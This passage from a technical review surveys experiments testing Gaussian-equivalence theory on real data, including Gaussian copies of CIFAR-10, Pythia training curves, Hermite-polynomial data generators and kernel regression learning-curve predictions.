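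In a simulation with 1,000 input dimensions and 1,000 units, the top eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between these perpendicular parts grew from about 4 at the start of training to about 63. In other simulations with ReLU units, freezing the directions of the perpendicular parts gave a lower test error than training them, so the structure that training creates seems to raise the test error.

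Gaussian equivalence can still apply to a trained network if we freeze its layers and fit a new last layer on fresh examples. The feature map then doesn't depend on those examples, and the theorem by Saeed and Montanari covers the training error as long as the new layer's weights β̂ stay in a domain of Gaussianity. That condition is hard to check for a trained network, and is most likely to fail if a few features align with the target and get large weights.

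## Do networks trained on real data behave as the Gaussian theory says?

Photographs and text have no known θ*, so researchers can't measure the overlap during training and compare loss curves instead. Some build a Gaussian copy of a dataset, with the same mean and covariance, and check how long into training a network does equally well with both. Others check whether formulas derived for Gaussian inputs predict the final error on real images.

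### Training on copies of CIFAR-10

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, made copies of CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 images in three colours (d = 3,072) and ten classes. One copy is a mixture of ten Gaussians, each with the mean and covariance of one class. They could not make a copy that also matched the third cumulants and had no higher ones, because only Gaussians have finitely many non-zero cumulants. For closer copies they used generative networks. One set came from ten WGANs (networks trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones), and another, cifar5m, came from a diffusion model.

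They trained the same network on each set, from the same starting weights, and always measured accuracy on real CIFAR-10 test images. For ResNet18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, the accuracy matched that of a network trained on real images for a while:

| Training images | Steps before the accuracies part |
|---|---|
| Ten Gaussians | about 50 |
| WGAN | about 1,000 |
| cifar5m | about 2,000 |

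The whole run takes about 78,000 steps, so the Gaussian copy is an adequate substitute only at the very beginning. A two-layer network, two other convolutional networks and a vision transformer went through the same sequence. The two-layer network eventually did better on real images when trained on the ten Gaussians than when trained on the WGAN images. For this simple network, then, an accurate mean and covariance mattered more than approximate higher cumulants.

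Random starting weights could explain the early agreement, because projections of the inputs onto random weights typically look Gaussian. Refinetti and colleagues tested this with a ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet, whose weights are large and strongly correlated. It learned faster than from random weights, but the curves separated in the same order.

Equal accuracy is weaker evidence than equal behaviour, because two networks can be right equally often on different images. The curves also don't show which part of a cumulant matters. The WGAN and cifar5m images probably have somewhat different third and fourth cumulants, yet the two accuracies stayed close long after accuracy for the Gaussian copy had fallen behind. Refinetti and colleagues suspect that only a small part of each cumulant affects learning at that stage.

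### Why the mean comes first

Refinetti and colleagues explain the order in a model with one sigmoidal unit and two classes. Two input coordinates are uniform on one of two rectangles, depending on the class, and the others are standard Gaussians. While the unit's weighted sum is small, we can expand its output in powers of that sum. At lowest order, the weights move along

m = (mean of class +1) − (mean of class −1).

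The next-order term adds the within-class covariance C, and the weights settle along C⁻¹m. This is the direction of Fisher's linear discriminant, the classical rule for separating two Gaussian classes with the same covariance. The second-order term adds no new information about the classes, but the third-order term contains the within-class fourth cumulant, which turns the weights towards the best boundary.

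In the simulation, the unit passed through these stages in order. A unit trained on the matching Gaussian mixture stopped at the linear discriminant, while one trained on the rectangles reached zero error. Equations that assume Gaussian inputs predicted the test error on the rectangles accurately at first, but their predictions later became inaccurate.

The expansion explains why the mean and covariance matter first when they carry information about the label. It soon stops applying to a deep network, because the weights move too far from their starting values.

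### Testing on copies instead

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the design by training on real images and testing on copies, which is closer to the question of what an ordinary network learns. They used several sizes of two modern architectures, ConvNeXt V2 and Swin Transformer V2, on CIFAR-10, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 200,000 ImageNet pictures.

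On Gaussian copies of CIFAR-10, accuracy rose early in training and then fell, often to below the 10 per cent expected from guessing. On copies that keep only the distribution of each pixel, accuracy peaked earlier and at a lower value. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST showed little of this fall, probably because their copies look realistic. A Gaussian copy of a handwritten digit is legible, whereas a copy of a CIFAR-10 picture is unrecognisable. Network size made little difference.

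They also edited real images, using a linear map to give the pictures of one class the mean and covariance of another while changing each picture as little as possible. After about 1,000 training steps, ConvNeXt assigned more than 40 per cent of the edited images to the class whose mean and covariance had been imposed. This is stronger evidence than accuracy on copies, because an edited picture of a truck still contains the truck's higher-order structure, yet the network often classified it by the mean and covariance instead.

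The late fall in accuracy is harder to interpret. It shows that the mean and covariance no longer determine the output, but a fully trained network may also fail on Gaussian images because they look nothing like its training data.

### Text and larger models

For text, the natural counterparts of moments are the frequencies of single tokens (words or parts of words), pairs, triples and so on. Belrose and colleagues prove that if each token is encoded as a vector with a single 1 and 0s elsewhere, every moment of the encoded text is one of these frequencies, and vice versa. Text generated from the frequencies of neighbouring pairs is therefore the counterpart of the Gaussian copy.

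In Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, the loss on text generated from the frequencies of single tokens or token pairs was measured at saved points during training. It reached a low point after 64 to 256 steps, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. This second fall did not occur in the image experiments. The likely reason for it is in-context learning, in which the model infers the statistics of a passage from the tokens it has already read. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the second fall began at about the same stage of training as the loss started to decrease from one position to the next within a passage.

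Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, built copies of a text dataset that keep only the interactions between tokens up to a chosen order. The transformers they trained stopped improving on low-order interactions while still learning high-order ones. Chang and Bergen (2025), cited in *Position* (2026), found that language models form a subnetwork early in training that predicts the next token from the current one.

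The same paper raises an objection to the usual reading of all these results. Networks might learn the most common patterns first, and natural data might happen to contain many patterns that low-order statistics describe well. The order of learning would then come from the data, not from the network.

*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) trained networks on data edited to remove simple patterns, so that all classes had the same mean, or the same mean and covariance. The networks learned more slowly. But after many epochs, some networks trained on data with equalised covariances reached a lower loss than on the original data, because the editing itself can put information about the label into the higher-order statistics.

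### Images without labels, and phases without amplitudes

The sequence doesn't depend on class labels. Bardone and colleagues trained a standard diffusion model to remove noise from greyscale CIFAR-10 images. For about 1,000 steps, its loss on real test images equalled its loss on samples from a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. After that, its loss on real images was lower. They found the same sequence on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs.

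*A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* separates covariance from higher-order statistics using the Fourier transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). If the statistics are the same everywhere in the image, as they roughly are in a texture, the amplitudes determine the covariance and the phases affect only higher-order statistics.

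A two-layer network was trained to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace. It was then tested on ordinary patches and on patches whose phases had been swapped between the classes. At first the loss was similar on both test sets, so the network was relying on amplitudes. Later the loss on the swapped patches rose, but there was no long wait between the two stages.

They then changed the training data to find out why the wait was so short. Setting all amplitudes to one delayed learning considerably. Giving both classes the amplitudes of the cotton patches made learning much faster again, although the amplitudes then carried no information about the class. ResNet18 behaved the same way on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet images grouped into ten classes. So the covariance speeds up learning from the phases on real images too, even when it is useless for classification. The theoretical size of the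 speed-up is a conjecture, because its derivation leaves out one of the noise terms. The derivation also assumes that a few directions have very large variance.

### What the curves say about sample counts

The main predictions of the Gaussian theory are powers of d, and a curve measured at a single d can't show how a quantity scales with d. The 50 steps in the CIFAR-10 experiment, with 128 images per step, use 6,400 images, or about 2d. At the same d, the best low-degree test for the spiked cumulant model would need 9.4 million samples (d²), and online SGD would need 29 billion (d³).

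This doesn't refute the model, because CIFAR-10 violates its assumptions. The ten classes differ in mean and covariance, the higher-order structure is probably related to the covariance, and a convolutional network's small filters don't have to search through all 3,072 dimensions at once.

Early agreement with a Gaussian copy is not evidence for the exponents either. If the classes have different means, a network can start learning from about d samples whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. The early part of the curve then corresponds to a problem with exponent 1, where the theory's prediction is least distinctive.

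A direct test would train networks on images of several sizes and measure how the number of samples needed to depart from the Gaussian curve grows with d. Few studies have done anything like this. The FastICA runs on ImageNet patches with 2d and 2d² samples come close, but FastICA is a different algorithm. Changing the image size also changes the data. In the cotton patches, for example, the amplitudes grew with patch size, so the measured power of d would reflect both the dimension and the changing covariance.

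### A generator with adjustable cumulants

With real images, nobody can change one cumulant and leave everything else alone. Üre, Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data*, propose a generator that comes closer to this. It starts from a Gaussian vector z and outputs

x = W σ(Fz), with σ(t) = c₀ + c₁He_1(t) + c₂He_2(t) + … + c_ℓHe_ℓ(t),

where F and W are matrices and σ acts on each coordinate. If only c₀ and c₁ are non-zero, x is exactly Gaussian. Higher coefficients make it non-Gaussian.

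In their main experiment, both matrices are the identity, the dimension is 128, c₀ = 0.4, c₁ = 0.5, and the sum stops at degree 3. Each coordinate then has variance c₁² + 2c₂² + 6c₃². If c₃ = 0, each coordinate's third cumulant is 6c₁²c₂ + 8c₂³, so a nonzero c₂ produces skewness. If c₂ = 0, the distribution is symmetric about its mean, and c₃ changes the kurtosis but not the skewness.

Üre and colleagues train a network with 512 ReLU units by online SGD to distinguish these inputs from standard Gaussian ones. They measure its loss on fresh inputs of the same kind, and on a test set that replaces the generated class with Gaussian inputs of the same mean and covariance. When c₂ = c₃ = 0, the two test sets have the same distribution. When either coefficient is non-zero, the network first learns what the two sets have in common. Later, its loss becomes lower on the non-Gaussian set than on the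 Gaussian one.

They repeated this with a generator trained on the T-shirts in Fashion-MNIST. They replaced its tanh activation with a Hermite sum up to degree 5 and varied the degree-3 and degree-5 coefficients. The curves again differed once these coefficients were non-zero. The inputs were generated images, so the experiment is closer to real data but is not a test on it.

The control over the cumulants is less complete than the paper suggests:

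- Changing c₂ or c₃ also changes the variance. With c₂ = 0.3, for example, it rises from 0.25 to 0.43. Each curve has a fair Gaussian comparison, but curves for different coefficients differ in covariance as well as in shape.
- Finitely many coefficients can't produce arbitrary cumulants, because the variance limits their size. With terms up to degree 2, a coordinate with variance 1 can't have a skewness above 2.83.

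The task is also easy without higher cumulants. The difference between the class means has length 0.4√128 ≈ 4.5, and when c₂ = c₃ = 0, a linear rule along this difference misclassifies only about 0.1 per cent of inputs. The experiment therefore measures when a network starts to use extra information, not how many samples it needs when only the higher cumulants distinguish the classes.

### Predicting the final error on real images

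Two studies compared Gaussian formulas for the final error with results on real images. Both trained only a linear predictor on fixed features.

Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues kept the real labels in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* (2021). They treated the features and the signal behind the label as jointly Gaussian and proved formulas for the training and test error. For ridge regression, the formulas depend only on the covariance of the features, the average of label times features, and the average squared label. The researchers measured these three quantities on the full dataset of 70,000 images, then predicted the error after training on a smaller sample.

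In *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) kept real images but replaced the labels. They drew a random direction θ₀ in feature space and used θ₀·x plus noise as the label, or its sign for classification. This separates the effect of the images from the effect of the labels.

| Study | Images and features | Labels | Method | Does the Gaussian formula match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
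| Loureiro and colleagues | MNIST: pixels, random features, scattering transform; Fashion-MNIST: trained network features | Real | Ridge regression, squared error | Yes |
| Loureiro and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST, trained network features | Real | Ridge regression, classification error | No |
| Loureiro and colleagues | Greyscale CIFAR-10 | Real (animal or not) | Logistic regression | No |
| Pesce and colleagues | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10, random features | Random direction | Ridge and logistic regression | Yes |
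| Pesce and colleagues | Greyscale CIFAR-10: pixels, scattering transform, orthogonal projections | Random direction | Least squares | Training error yes, test error no |

(A scattering transform is a fixed set of wavelet filters.)

For ridge regression, the formula matches the test error on real data closely, including the sharp peak that occurs when the number of examples is close to the number of features. This match is less surprising than it looks, because squared loss and squared error depend mostly on means and covariances, which Loureiro and colleagues took from the real data. When they measured the same ridge predictor by its classification error, which depends on the shape of the distribution, the formula was clearly wrong. Even for squared error, the formula becomes less accurate as the training sample approaches the full dataset, because it assumes that the predictor can eventually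 reproduce every label, while the real test error stays above zero.

For logistic regression, they compared real CIFAR-10 images with images from a generative network. The formula worked for the generated images but failed for the real ones, where the predictions had a different distribution, especially in the tails. The generated images also had labels from a teacher network, so both the images and the labels differed between the two cases. The results of Pesce and colleagues suggest that the labels explain much of the failure, since the formula also worked for logistic regression on real images with random labels, at least after a random feature map.

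### Matches that say little, and mismatches with a cause

The exact match of the training error in the last row of the table is less informative than it looks. When there are more examples than features and no penalty, the error left after least squares is the part of the label noise that the features can't fit. With noise variance Δ, n examples and d features, it averages

Δ(1 − d/n)

whatever the inputs are, as long as none of the features is redundant. The curve would match for almost any dataset.

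The test error does depend on the distribution of the inputs. For Gaussian inputs it is Δ/(1 − d/n), including the noise in the test labels, so with n = 2d it is 2Δ. If each input is instead Gaussian with variance 1/2 or 3/2 with equal probability, the training error stays at Δ/2, but the test error rises to about 2.15Δ. Pesce and colleagues suspect that the mismatch they found has a similar cause. They think different groups of images have different covariances, and that random features even these out while the other transformations don't.

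They also studied labels related to the structure of the inputs, using two Gaussian clusters centred at μ and −μ (up to scaling). When θ₀ has a component along μ, their single-Gaussian formula fails for ridge and logistic regression, although for ridge regression the discrepancy disappears as the penalty goes to zero, provided there are more examples than features. Real class labels are usually related to clusters in this way. The Gaussian in the ridge formula has identity covariance, which leaves out the extra variance that the clusters create along μ. A Gaussian with the full covariance should give the right error for ridge regression, which would reconcile this failure with the good ridge predictions for real labels by Loureiro and colleagues.

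### Sample counts for kernel regression

*Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to predicting how many training examples are needed on real images. Kernel regression predicts a label from the labels of similar training examples, and very wide networks whose weights barely move during training behave the same way. According to the theory of kernel regression, a target is easy to learn if it lies along an eigenfunction of the kernel with a large eigenvalue. Finding the eigenfunctions for real data normally takes a large numerical computation.

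Karkada and colleagues propose using the answer for Gaussian data. Let z₁, z₂, … be the projections of an image onto its principal components, each rescaled to variance 1, and let γ₁, γ₂, … be the original variances. The eigenfunctions are then products of Hermite polynomials in the z's. A product with degree aᵢ in zᵢ has eigenvalue

c_k γ₁^(a₁) γ₂^(a₂) …, where k = a₁ + a₂ + …

and the constants c_k depend on the kernel. Suppose c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.1. Then h₂(z₁) with γ₁ = 1 has eigenvalue 0.1, while the linear function z₅₀ with γ₅₀ = 0.01 has eigenvalue 0.01, so kernel regression learns the quadratic function first. With isotropic inputs, degree alone would decide the order.

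They used this formula to predict learning curves on cifar5m, SVHN and ImageNet. For polynomial targets on ImageNet, they also predicted the number of samples needed to reach a squared error of 0.5, including the constant factor. For real labels, they first had to measure how much of the label lies along each polynomial. The polynomials overlap slightly because real images are not exactly Gaussian, so they made the polynomials orthogonal on the actual data.

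The Gaussian theory agrees less well with trained networks as the individual input coordinates become less Gaussian. Agreement is best on CIFAR, then SVHN, then MNIST, and worst on tabular data, so the theory fits complicated images better than simple ones.

They also trained three-layer ReLU networks that learn features, on Gaussian inputs and on cifar5m. The training time to reach a squared error of 0.1 was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the predicted eigenvalue. In the example above, z₅₀ would take about three times as long to learn as h₂(z₁). This supports the Gaussian theory's prediction of the order in which feature-learning networks learn targets on real images, but the theory's direct predictions of sample size are for kernel regression, which doesn't learn features.
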